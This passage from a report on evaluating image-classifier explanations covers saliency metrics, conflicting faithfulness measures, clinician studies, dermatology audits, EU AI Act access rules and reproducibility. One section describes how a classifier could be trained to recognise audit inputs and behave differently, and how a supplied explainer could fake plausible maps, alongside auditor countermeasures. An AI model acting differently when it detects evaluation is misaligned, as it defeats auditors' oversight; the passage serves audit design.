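The subject's position can also inflate the overlap. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that always highlights the middle can look accurate. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that saliency benchmarks have long corrected for this, but that applied papers often show only a few maps as illustrations. Readers then cannot tell whether a map is informative or just highlights where the subject usually is.

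Recent benchmarks still often use outlines drawn by people. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies 13 explanation methods to eight CNNs and transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the same settings, which makes the comparison between networks much fairer than usual. But its measure of location still compares the maps with regions that people labelled, so it should be read alongside the benchmark's separate measures of faithfulness.

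### Removing segments, adding noise and randomising weights

IROF, which Ahmad and colleagues used to test their causal graphs, is a deletion test for regions:

1. Divide the image into segments, and give each the average importance of its pixels.
2. Replace the segments with an average value, one after another, starting with the most important.
3. After each step, divide the score for the class by its original value.
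4. Calculate the area above the resulting curve, and average it over many images.

If the score falls to 40%, 20%, 10% and 0% of its original value over four steps, the area under the curve is 0.30 and IROF is 0.70. Removing whole segments makes it harder for a noisy map to get a high IROF by removing pixels scattered across the image. But back-ups still lower IROF, and the result depends on how the program divides the image.

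Ahmad and colleagues also measured stability. They added noise to an image and divided the change in the explanation by the change in the image, then took the largest ratio over ten runs. Lower is better, because two nearly identical images should usually have similar explanations. But a map that is the same for every image gets a perfect score of 0. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found a similar problem when comparing methods on satellite images. On two of the three datasets, random maps scored better than every real method on one measure of sensitivity to small changes.

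Another check tests whether an explanation of a trained network depends on what the network learned, as it should. Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and producing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the trained network uses, and may only trace the edges in the picture. The check is good at catching bad explainers, but passing it is weak evidence that an explainer is good, because maps made of random noise also change each time. The satellite comparison notes that such maps can get high scores. ReX should pass almost automatically, since it builds its map from the classifier's outputs. The check also requires white-box access.

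### One explanation, opposite verdicts

Measures of an explanation's quality can disagree even when everyone knows exactly how the classifier works. Suppose a classifier returns "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.9 if the image contains both halves of the corner mark or both halves of a shadow on the lung, and with a probability of 0.1 otherwise. A scan contains both the mark and the shadow, and two explainers explain the prediction differently. Sufficiency measures how much the probability falls when only the part of the image named in the explanation remains, and this fall should be small. Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability falls when the program removes that part, and this fall should be large.

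| Explanation | Probability with only these pixels | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mark | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Half the mark and half the shadow | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each explanation is perfect by one measure and useless by the other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity treats the map as a prediction of how the score will change:

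infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the map, I is a random change subtracted from the image x, and s is the classifier's score. If the map predicts a fall of 0.2 and the score falls by 0.5, the squared error is 0.09. The measure averages these errors over many changes, and lower is better.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the word "faithful" rather than to measurement error. The word doesn't specify which altered images to compare with the original, what response supports the explanation or how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's purpose should determine these choices. An inspector needs comprehensiveness to find out whether erasing the mark would change the prediction, and sufficiency to find out whether the mark alone could produce it.

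The example also weakens Karimi's claim that disagreement in the field comes from ignoring the true causal model. This classifier's causal model can be stated in one sentence, yet the measures still give different results. We can use the model to answer both questions correctly, but not to decide which one to ask.

If the purpose of an explanation determines the choice of measure, a developer could calculate every measure and then find a purpose that suits the most flattering one. Stating the purpose and the measure before running the test would make this harder.

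### The same measure in different toolkits

In 2023, Le and colleagues found that even a single measure could give wildly different numbers. They took one handwritten digit and three explanations of its classification, then computed infidelity with the original code and with three toolkits, using the default settings:

| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
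| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

Le and colleagues attribute the differences in scores to each program's default way of changing the image. Every program ranked the three explanations in the same order, but the gaps between them varied. GradientShap scored much closer to the plain gradient map than to Integrated Gradients in Captum, but closer to Integrated Gradients in the other programs. Someone who compared a Quantus score from one paper with an InterpretDL score from another would wrongly conclude that the plain gradient map was the best of the three.

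This experiment used one image and the software of the time, so it does not show how far today's versions disagree. The resulting advice to compare scores only within one toolkit, and to report its version and settings, still holds. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* suggests that the problem persists in another form. Toolkits now offer common implementations of many measures, but do not standardise how researchers combine the results, which controls they include or which statistics they use.

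### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building test cases with known answers. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with small hand-built models, so the correct importance of each input follows from the model's formula. That importance still depends on the baseline used for comparison. If a model's output is 3x and x is 2, the input's importance is 6 with a baseline of 0, but 3 with a baseline of 1. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the correct importance through interventions on the inputs. This is closer to what causal explainers are meant to measure, though it could favour explainers that happen to intervene in the same way as the test.

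For images, it is not enough to know how the pictures were made, because a network may not learn what its designers expect. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, dealt with this by checking the network as well. They generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. They made colour a useful clue in ambiguous cases, let the shape of the blocks go with the class only where the legs already settled it, and kept the background unrelated to the class. After training a network, they changed one feature at a time:

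| Feature | Predictions that changed | Share of the change in score that a straight line explains |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 75% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 31% |
| Background | 2.6% | 1% |

The background carried no information, yet the network responded to it, though not in a consistent direction. Someone who knew only how the pictures were made would have missed this.

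The images in such tests are usually simple. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses pictures of a square on a plain background, where a program can read both brightness levels directly from the pixels. An explainer that succeeds on these images may still fail on a chest X-ray, where features overlap and nobody can adjust them one by one. The tests are better at ruling methods out than at showing that they work. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that cannot separate the colour of a block from its shape in their animal images is unlikely to do better with overlapping features in photographs.

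### Scoring counterfactual images

A counterfactual image needs different tests because it is an edited picture and not a ranking of pixels. Researchers usually ask whether the label changed, how far the edit moved from the original and whether the result looks real:

| Measure | What it calculates | How an uninformative edit can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Label-change rate | Share of edited images that receive the requested label | By using an invisible adversarial pattern |
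| Distance | Difference from the original, in pixels or in LPIPS | By hardly changing the image |
| FID | Difference between two sets of images, according to a trained network | By hardly changing the images |
| Second-network score | How closely another network agrees about the edited image | By changing what the other network uses, whether or not it matters most to this one |

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) gives the formula for FID, the usual measure of realism:

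FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

InceptionV3, a standard network, turns each image into a list of features. μ₁ and Σ₁ are the average and covariance of these features for the original images, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are the same for the edited ones. A program that returned every image unchanged would score a perfect 0. The paper therefore also describes splitting the images so that no edited image is compared with its own original. Unchanged images would still score very well.

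Measures of distance and realism often reward the same thing. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Manhattan distance, LPIPS and FID ranked methods similarly, and that methods that changed the label more often tended to do worse on all three. A method that wins on all three may therefore have been shown only to make small changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* drops both kinds of measure. It argues that FID scores a whole set of images when the user sees only one, and that distance favours many small changes over one clear, readable change.

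Second-network scores, such as Bender and colleagues' test on a copy of the classifier, are meant to expose adversarial edits. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) adapts the idea to networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, by averaging the difference between the two networks' predictions. A second-network score is probably the most useful addition to the label-change rate, but it does not quite measure faithfulness. An edit that exploits a quirk unique to the hospital's classifier fails the test even though it correctly shows what that classifier responds to.

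### Do explanations help people?

An explanation can be faithful and still fail to help the person who reads it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies with clinicians. Of the 34 that measured decision-making, 23 reported a positive effect, six a mixed one, four none and one a negative one. Trust improved in 24 of 33 studies. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

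Trust is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because people can trust a wrong one. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its output than when it didn't. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces considered the AI support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had limited effect on their overall performance.

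A large dermatology study separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, after Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had released a preprint. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin marks was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Each participant saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with one type of explanation. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

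| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. That would happen if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them notice its mistakes. The overall gains depend on how often the AI is wrong. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would beat the bare prediction until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. Their lead in the last column is therefore not evidence that they help people judge a prediction. The heat maps made little difference in either direction.

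In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians suggested diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases with help from a CNN. Their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI raised that rate by 21.5 percentage points. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published study, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and that wrong advice did not mislead them. The preprint only weakly supports the first claim. Written explanations raised accuracy by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

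The second statement also needs qualifying. Doctors who are right about one case in nine have little accuracy to lose when the AI misleads them. Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which suggests that expertise offers some protection. Both groups worked from photographs, without the patient's history or an examination, and none of the explanations came from a causal method.

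Sixt and colleagues came closer to testing a causal explanation. They asked 240 people which features of the block animals mattered to the network and analysed 192 valid responses. One group saw counterfactual images, another saw automatically discovered concepts, and a third saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the network's score. The counterfactual images came from a network that can run backward, so no separate generator could distort them.

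| Share of correct answers | Counterfactual images | Sorted grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |

Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the sorted grid, which anyone who can read the network's scores could make. But they did help people find the hidden colour bias, the kind of problem an auditor looks for. The concepts did worse than guessing, partly because they highlighted whole regions in which colour, shape and position overlapped.

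The background changed very slightly from one counterfactual image to the next, and 12 participants took this as a sign that it mattered. Sixt and colleagues count that answer as wrong. Yet changing the background altered 2.6% of the network's predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which they count as relevant. Whether the participants were wrong depends on whether a "relevant" feature is one that can change the label or one that pushes the label in a consistent direction.

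## What can an outsider learn about a classifier this way?

An inspector wants an explainer for what it can show about a particular classifier, often one whose developer has no interest in helping. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five programs that sort skin marks into benign and malignant. Getting hold of the programs was a large part of the work:

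| Classifier | What it is | How the team got it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | A copy of a famous academic classifier | Used an existing reproduction, trained on the original data |
| ModelDerm 2018 | An academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe | Downloaded public weights; the developers declined to share the later version |
| Scanoma | A smartphone app | Unzipped the app's installation file, which contained the weights |
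| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | A smartphone app | Unzipped the installation file |
| SIIM-ISIC | An imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition | Trained three networks in place of the original 90 |

The developers of other prominent systems refused to provide their weights, so the sample partly reflects who was willing to share and which companies had left their weights on customers' phones.

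### How the dermatologists read the classifiers

The team used a generative adversarial network to make counterfactual images:

1. The generator receives a photograph and a target range for the classifier's output, such as 0.9 to 1.
2. Training rewards it for edited images that look real, that produce an output in this range, and from which it can recover the original.
3. It makes two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant.
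4. Two dermatologists independently judge which version looks more like a melanoma, without knowing which is which. They then list the differences in their own words.

DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier on ordinary photographs and one for each on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying device. Comparing two edited versions with each other is a sensible precaution, because any flaw that the generator adds to every image appears in both. The team also changed the training to make the generator less likely to add features that are typical of melanomas but irrelevant to the classifier.

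Neither step fully answers the objection that a generator can change several things at once. The team also reduced the weight on staying close to the original image from 100 to 3, partly to make the changes visible to people. The classifiers might have responded to smaller edits that no dermatologist would notice.

After thousands of comparisons, the dermatologists had found both familiar signs of melanoma and features that doctors don't normally use:

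| Feature | Effect on the prediction | Known sign of melanoma? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Usually more malignant, especially for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | No |
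| Skin grooves around the lesion | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Pinker image | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier | No |
| Darker surrounding skin in photographs | More malignant | Unclear; it could reflect skin tone or lighting |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs, which makes its exception less surprising. A heat map would probably not have shown most of these features, because colour, texture and pigment patterns overlap within the lesion.

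How often a feature appears in the pairs depends partly on how common the feature is, how readily the generator changes it and how easily a dermatologist sees it, so the frequency does not show how strongly the feature affects the output.

It is harder to establish why a classifier learned a shortcut than to show that it uses one. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the university's account of the study, co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why a classifier links hair with melanoma, but in dermoscopic images, hair usually shifted predictions toward benign.

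### Checking a finding without the generator

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of colour directly by shifting it in all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a fixed formula and running the classifiers again. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

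This is the strongest result in the study because it doesn't depend on a generator or on anyone's interpretation. In practice, a different camera or lamp could change the prediction. But the team had no reliable way to edit most of the other features separately, so the findings about hair and skin grooves depend on the generator and two dermatologists' interpretations.

The audit also tested the five classifiers' accuracy on 282 images known not to overlap with anyone's training data, and none did well. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which images looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with doctors about what looks suspicious is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the diagnoses are right.

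### DREAM and the size of each signal

DREAM, a related auditing procedure, also estimates how much each feature matters. Its developers examined networks trained to predict a patient's sex from dermoscopic images and race from chest X-rays. The sex classifiers were transformers, with an AUC of 0.78 on images from hospitals outside the training set. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image from one class above a random image from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

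To find candidate features, the researchers compared groups of similar images and generated 1,000 pairs of "female" and "male" counterfactuals. They then measured each feature's importance by reweighting the test images. Suppose that 80 of 100 images with visible hair come from men. Each of those gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the 20 from women gets 1/0.2 = 5, so both groups have a total weight of 100. After the same step for images without hair, hair no longer helps to predict sex. The feature's share of the performance is

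(AUC before − AUC after) / (AUC before − 0.5)

Hair accounted for about 37% of the classifiers' ability to predict sex, which corresponds to a fall in AUC from 0.78 to about 0.68. Seven signals together, including age, redness and rulers in the picture, accounted for 44%, so more than half remained unexplained.

Reweighting leaves every image unchanged, so it is not an intervention. If hair always appeared with some other feature, the calculation would attribute the effects of both to hair. The result also depends on the test images. Only two of them contained stickers on the skin, so the measured importance of stickers was minimal, even though they seemed to be a signal and the networks may have learned to use them.

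### Does the diagnosis depend on race?

If a network can learn to predict race or sex from an image, the image contains that information, but a diagnostic classifier may not use it. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, tried to find out whether a chest X-ray classifier uses information about race. They trained a diffusion model to separate information about a patient's self-reported race from the rest of the scan, generated Asian, Black and White versions of each scan, and tested statistically whether the classifier's predictions depended on the version.

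They applied the test to 100 classifiers for each of two public collections. It flagged about 96% of the strongly biased classifiers and about 15% of the least biased ones. If a regulator screened 100 classifiers, 10 of them strongly biased, the test would at these rates flag about 10 of those and 14 of the other 90, so most of the flagged classifiers would not be strongly biased. Some of the 14 might be slightly biased, because the "least biased" group was not entirely free of bias. A flag is still a good reason to investigate further.

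The detection rates also depend on the generator. For real scans, nobody knows which classifiers are biased, so Ma and colleagues used the same diffusion model to define the bias that their test was supposed to find. A separate network recognised the intended race in 89–94% of the generated scans. But doctors cannot normally see race in an X-ray, so they can't confirm by eye that nothing else changed. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which classifiers were biased, the test had a similar detection rate (96%) but more false alarms (22%).

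### Testing the audit on classifiers with a known target

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked whether an audit like DeGrave and colleagues' would find the right answer when that answer was known in advance. They built a diffusion model that can vary seven signs from a dermatology checklist, such as pigmentation and visible blood vessels. They also trained control classifiers that each detect a single sign, which a good audit should identify as the most important.

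The audit failed its first test, under a rule the researchers had written down beforehand. It reported that a classifier trained to detect a blue-white veil responded mainly to blood vessels and pigmentation. The control classifier was probably at fault, because veils were so rare that its two groups of training images differed much more in blood vessels than in veils. When Rahman and colleagues matched the groups on the other signs, the audit identified the target for all 16 new control classifiers. TCAV, the activation-based method that Bjøru and colleagues also tested, identified it for 11.

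The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which left them nothing useful to learn. Even so, 11 of the 18 responded most to pigmentation, though weakly. An auditor who looked only at which feature had the largest effect could easily mistake this for a finding.

The real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly. Raising pigmentation increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. In the first group, the average increase was 3.12 before conversion to a probability, and an increase of that size multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' main finding with a different generator and different classifiers. However, the pigmentation control also changed other signs, and by one measure it changed the veil more than the pigmentation.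 The generated images were only 128 pixels wide.

### What each kind of access allows

Rahman and colleagues had full access to the classifiers they audited because they had trained them, but most outsiders have less access. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that audits should examine a system's inner workings and "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and internal test results, as well as its responses to queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box (query-only) access as the minimum for an informative audit. The two positions are compatible because queries can be enough to demonstrate a particular dependence but not to search for every possible one.

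For image classifiers, the methods described so far match the levels of access roughly as follows:

| What the outsider has | What she can do | What she can find | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Erase or add a feature; run ReX or Kelly and colleagues' counterfactual search | Whether a change flips the label | Whether a feature has an effect too small to flip it |
| Scores | Repeat the colour test; run Ma and colleagues' test for race | How much a change affects the output | Which internal parts are responsible |
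| Gradients | Train a generator against the classifier, as DeGrave and colleagues did | Features that nobody thought to test | Which filters carry the effect |
| Full weights | Switch off filters, retrain the network, run unlimited tests | Which internal parts carry the effect | Why the network learned it |
| Training data | Count how often a feature occurs with each label | Likely shortcuts and where they came from | Whether the classifier uses them, unless she can also run it |

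An auditor may have a classifier's training data without its weights, or its weights without the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically does not include training data. Even an auditor who sees only the labels a classifier returns needs suitable images to submit. Skin images are relatively easy to find, but someone inspecting a rare-disease classifier may have very few scans to test it with. *Access Denied* (2025) cites earlier work that identifies insufficient access as the main weakness of algorithm audits and says that investigators need "extraordinary efforts" to get enough.

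### Why an intervention is better evidence than a heat map

If erasing the mark on an X-ray changes the label, the inspector has evidence about the classifier itself, whereas a heat map that highlights the mark may be wrong. She should also erase a patch of the same size elsewhere, in case the classifier reacts to any edit. If only erasing the mark changes the label, and this happens on many scans, she has good evidence that the classifier uses the mark as a shortcut.

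In a study cited by Rahman and colleagues, surgeons' ink markings on skin raised the melanoma scores of a certified CNN. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it correctly called harmless, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, explains that the investigators put ink on real skin and compared the outputs before and after. They used no generator, and the change they tested also occurs in clinics. By contrast, DeGrave found that several groups developing COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays had published only one to three heat maps each, which would be unlikely to reveal a shortcut.

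### Why finding nothing proves little

If the inspector erases the mark from 100 randomly chosen scans and no label changes, she can be 95% confident that erasing it would change fewer than about 3% of labels on similar scans. This result does not cover other features or scans from another hospital. The test could also miss the mark's influence if another feature, such as a shadow on the lung, is enough to keep the label the same. The mark could still cause a false alarm in a patient without the shadow, so she should also add the mark to healthy scans.

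Broader searches can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their audit reveals little about features that rarely appear in the images, and that people may overlook patterns only a network can detect. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a shortcut the researchers had planted. An auditor who reports finding no shortcut should at least list the features and images she tested, and say whether her method can find a deliberately planted shortcut.

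### Could a developer hide a shortcut?

A developer who supplies both the classifier and the explainer could easily mislead an auditor. The explainer might outline the lungs on every X-ray without running the classifier. Its maps would look medically sensible even if the classifier relied on the mark. The auditor can guard against this by using her own explainer, or by trying the supplied one on a classifier she has trained to respond only to the mark. If she can do neither, she should treat the map as the developer's claim and test it by editing scans.

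The classifier itself could also behave differently during an audit. Masked images are easy to recognise, because ordinary scans do not have large rectangles of uniform grey. A developer could train the network to use only the lungs in masked images and the mark in all others. ReX would then return a patch of lung, even though the classifier relies on the mark in untouched scans. Reading the source code might not reveal this, because the behaviour would be in the weights.

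*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That holds only if the system cannot recognise the audit and is the same one that patients encounter. The auditor can make both more likely:

- She can make small edits that look natural, such as replacing the mark with ordinary background, and compare the results with those from masking.
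- She can use new images that the developer has never seen, and mix them with routine scans.
- She can run the same images through the hospital's installed program and through her own copy, and investigate any differences.
- If she has the weights, she can compare a digital fingerprint of her file with one from the installed program.

DeGrave and colleagues made a comparison like the third when they rebuilt the two apps' networks in their own software and tested them on 1,000 images. They were looking for conversion errors and found close or exact matches, but the same check could expose a substituted model. None of these precautions rules out a shortcut that appears only under rare conditions the auditor never tries. White-box access would help her look for one because, as Casper and colleagues point out, it permits retraining and stronger attacks, but she still could not test every possible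 image.

### What European authorities can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities access that DeGrave and colleagues did not have. Providers of high-risk AI systems must give market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authorities need for their tasks (European Commission, *Article 74*, text as of 27 July 2026).

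The authorities can get the source code only through a reasoned request. They must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and checks based on the data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. These provisions do not mention trained weights, which for a CNN usually reveal more than the code does. The authorities might also be able to obtain the weights through their general powers under EU product law.

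The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that extends the deadlines, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. The leasing industry's association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The later date probably applies to much diagnostic software, because the EU regulates medical devices as products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the problems with the original timetable partly to delays in preparing technical standards. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for certain products if other EU laws already provide equivalent protection.

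Article 74 does not give independent researchers access, and authorities must treat what they obtain as confidential. A university team repeating the dermatology audit would still depend on public weights, cooperative developers and apps it could unzip.

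## How much do missing code and data hinder an independent check?

To check an explainer rather than a classifier, an auditor has to repeat the explainer's published experiments. How much the auditor can repeat depends on which artefacts the explainer's developers released.

### Four grades of openness

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, sort studies by what outsiders can obtain:

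- **R1:** only the published report
- **R2:** the report and the code
- **R3:** the report and the data
- **R4:** the report, the code and the data

They selected 30 highly cited AI studies, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and allowed up to 40 hours of focused work on each. They excluded eight at the start because these required new data or special hardware. The other 22 were all R3 or R4, so the results don't cover studies that shared code without data. They counted a result as reproduced if it was identical or if different numbers led to the same conclusion.

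| Grade | Studies | All completed experiments reproduced | Some reproduced | None reproduced | No experiment completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 (code and data) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 (data only) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team therefore at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies with code and data, against 33% of those with data only. One of the five studies in the last column was Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 paper on visualising CNNs, a precursor of the masking methods. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a picture with a grey square and recorded how the classifier responded. The team finished none of the paper's 20 experiments.

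Even in the five R4 studies that count as full successes, the team had finished between 10% (one of ten) and 86% of the experiments. It completed every experiment in only three of the 22 studies.

I would also not attribute the whole gap to the code. With so few studies, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if sharing code made no difference (Fisher's exact test). Researchers who release their code may also be more careful in other ways. Gundersen and colleagues also moved some difficult cases into R3, namely studies that shared only compiled code and studies whose complicated data preparation the team would have had to redo. The papers also predate the checklists that the main AI conferences now use to encourage sharing.

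An experiment with random assignment avoids most of these problems. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, asked 85 teams to reproduce the numbers in a social science study of immigration and policy preferences. Some teams received the original code, while others received only a description of the methods and results. The teams with code matched the sign and statistical significance of the original results in 95.7% of cases, and the teams without it in 89.3%. They matched the results to the second decimal place in 76.9% and 48.1% of cases, respectively.

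Missing code therefore made the exact numbers much harder to reproduce but had little effect on the broad conclusion. Training a CNN and an image generator involves far more choices than a statistical analysis of survey data, so missing code is probably a bigger obstacle to checking explainers. Even with the code, almost a quarter of attempts to match the numbers exactly failed, which Breznau and colleagues attribute to mistakes and differences in procedure.

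Data problems were a surprisingly large obstacle to reproducing the AI studies. In five studies, the online dataset did not match the one specified in the paper, and four did not describe how the data was split into training and test sets. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced none of these, but they at least partly reproduced about four of the six studies that left out settings.

They also conclude that badly documented or incomplete code hardly matters as long as researchers share it. That conclusion is weaker, because only one of the seven studies with code failed, so there were almost no failures that bad documentation could have caused.

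### What the repositories contain

Even when a paper links to code, the code may not match the paper. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* covers 81 code repositories and 130 papers, which are closer to this report's subject than Gundersen and colleagues' sample. Hasić and Krivić classify about 95% of the repositories as research prototypes and report that two-thirds are inconsistent with their publications. An inconsistency can be as small as a changed default or as large as a different algorithm, so we cannot infer from this figure how many published results are wrong. But someone who runs the code will often be testing something different from someone who follows the paper.

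Two other surveys cover medical research. *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues, 2022) grades the repositories of every full paper at one specialist conference over five years. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to examine clinical studies that predict a diagnosis or an outcome and cite a standard reporting guideline.

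| | Medical imaging conference | Clinical prediction studies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 316 (2018–2022) | 3,967 (to August 2025) |
| Papers that share code | 30% in 2018, 75% in 2022 | 12% overall, 16% in 2025 |
| Repositories that list the software they need | 56% in 2022 | 38% |
| Repositories with trained weights | 22% in 2022 | Not measured |
| Repositories with a licence | Not measured | 35% |

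In medical imaging, sharing became much more common, but the repositories did not get better. Simkó and colleagues judged about one paper in five (64) repeatable, which required public data, a list of software and training code. They did not run the code, so the share that works is probably lower. Thirteen repositories were empty or had broken links. The researchers often found promises to release the code on publication, many of which had not been kept. The conference did not review repositories, so an empty one carried no penalty.

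Trained weights were the item most often missing. At the 2022 conference, about 16 of the 98 papers had a repository that included them.

Among the clinical studies, only 22% of repositories listed the software versions they needed, and 4% included tests. Of the repositories whose code used random numbers, 64% fixed the random seed, the starting value that makes a program draw the same numbers again. The language model agreed well with human reviewers on simple facts, such as whether a repository had a licence, but less well on whether the documentation was adequate. These studies are not about explainers, and many don't use images.

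Reporting guidelines may help. In 2025, 30% of studies that cited only the newer guideline, which explicitly encourages code sharing, shared their code, compared with 12% of those that cited only the older one. But the two groups may also differ in subject and in where they were published. Sounack and colleagues found that journals with more sharing did not necessarily have better repositories.

### Three attempts to repeat an explainer's results

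Replications of three non-causal explainers show how these gaps affect checks in practice. The least successful was *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* (Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues, 2024). LICO trains a classifier with two additional objectives that use text about each class, and its developers reported both clearer saliency maps and higher accuracy.

The developers' public code lacked the training loop, one of the two objectives and the program that computed insertion and deletion scores. In the paper, the other objective links individual pieces of text to individual feature maps, but the code first reduced the text for each class to a single list of numbers, which the replicators think makes the objective meaningless. Neither this code nor the version they then wrote from the paper gave the published results. The developers uploaded the incomplete code after a request but never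 answered the replicators' emails, sent over more than four weeks.

In the replication, LICO slightly lowered accuracy on all four datasets and worsened most of the saliency scores. For Grad-CAM, the insertion score minus the deletion score fell from 54.1 to 49.0 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but rose from 25.8 to 28.2 on CIFAR-10. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the results are not reproducible from the paper and the public code, and they accept that their own version may differ from the one the developers ran. It is therefore still unclear whether LICO fails or the replicators lacked an undocumented step.

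Their own report has a similar flaw. It gives the ImageNet network as ResNet18 in the text and as ResNet-50 in a table caption. They have published their code, so a reader can check which is right.

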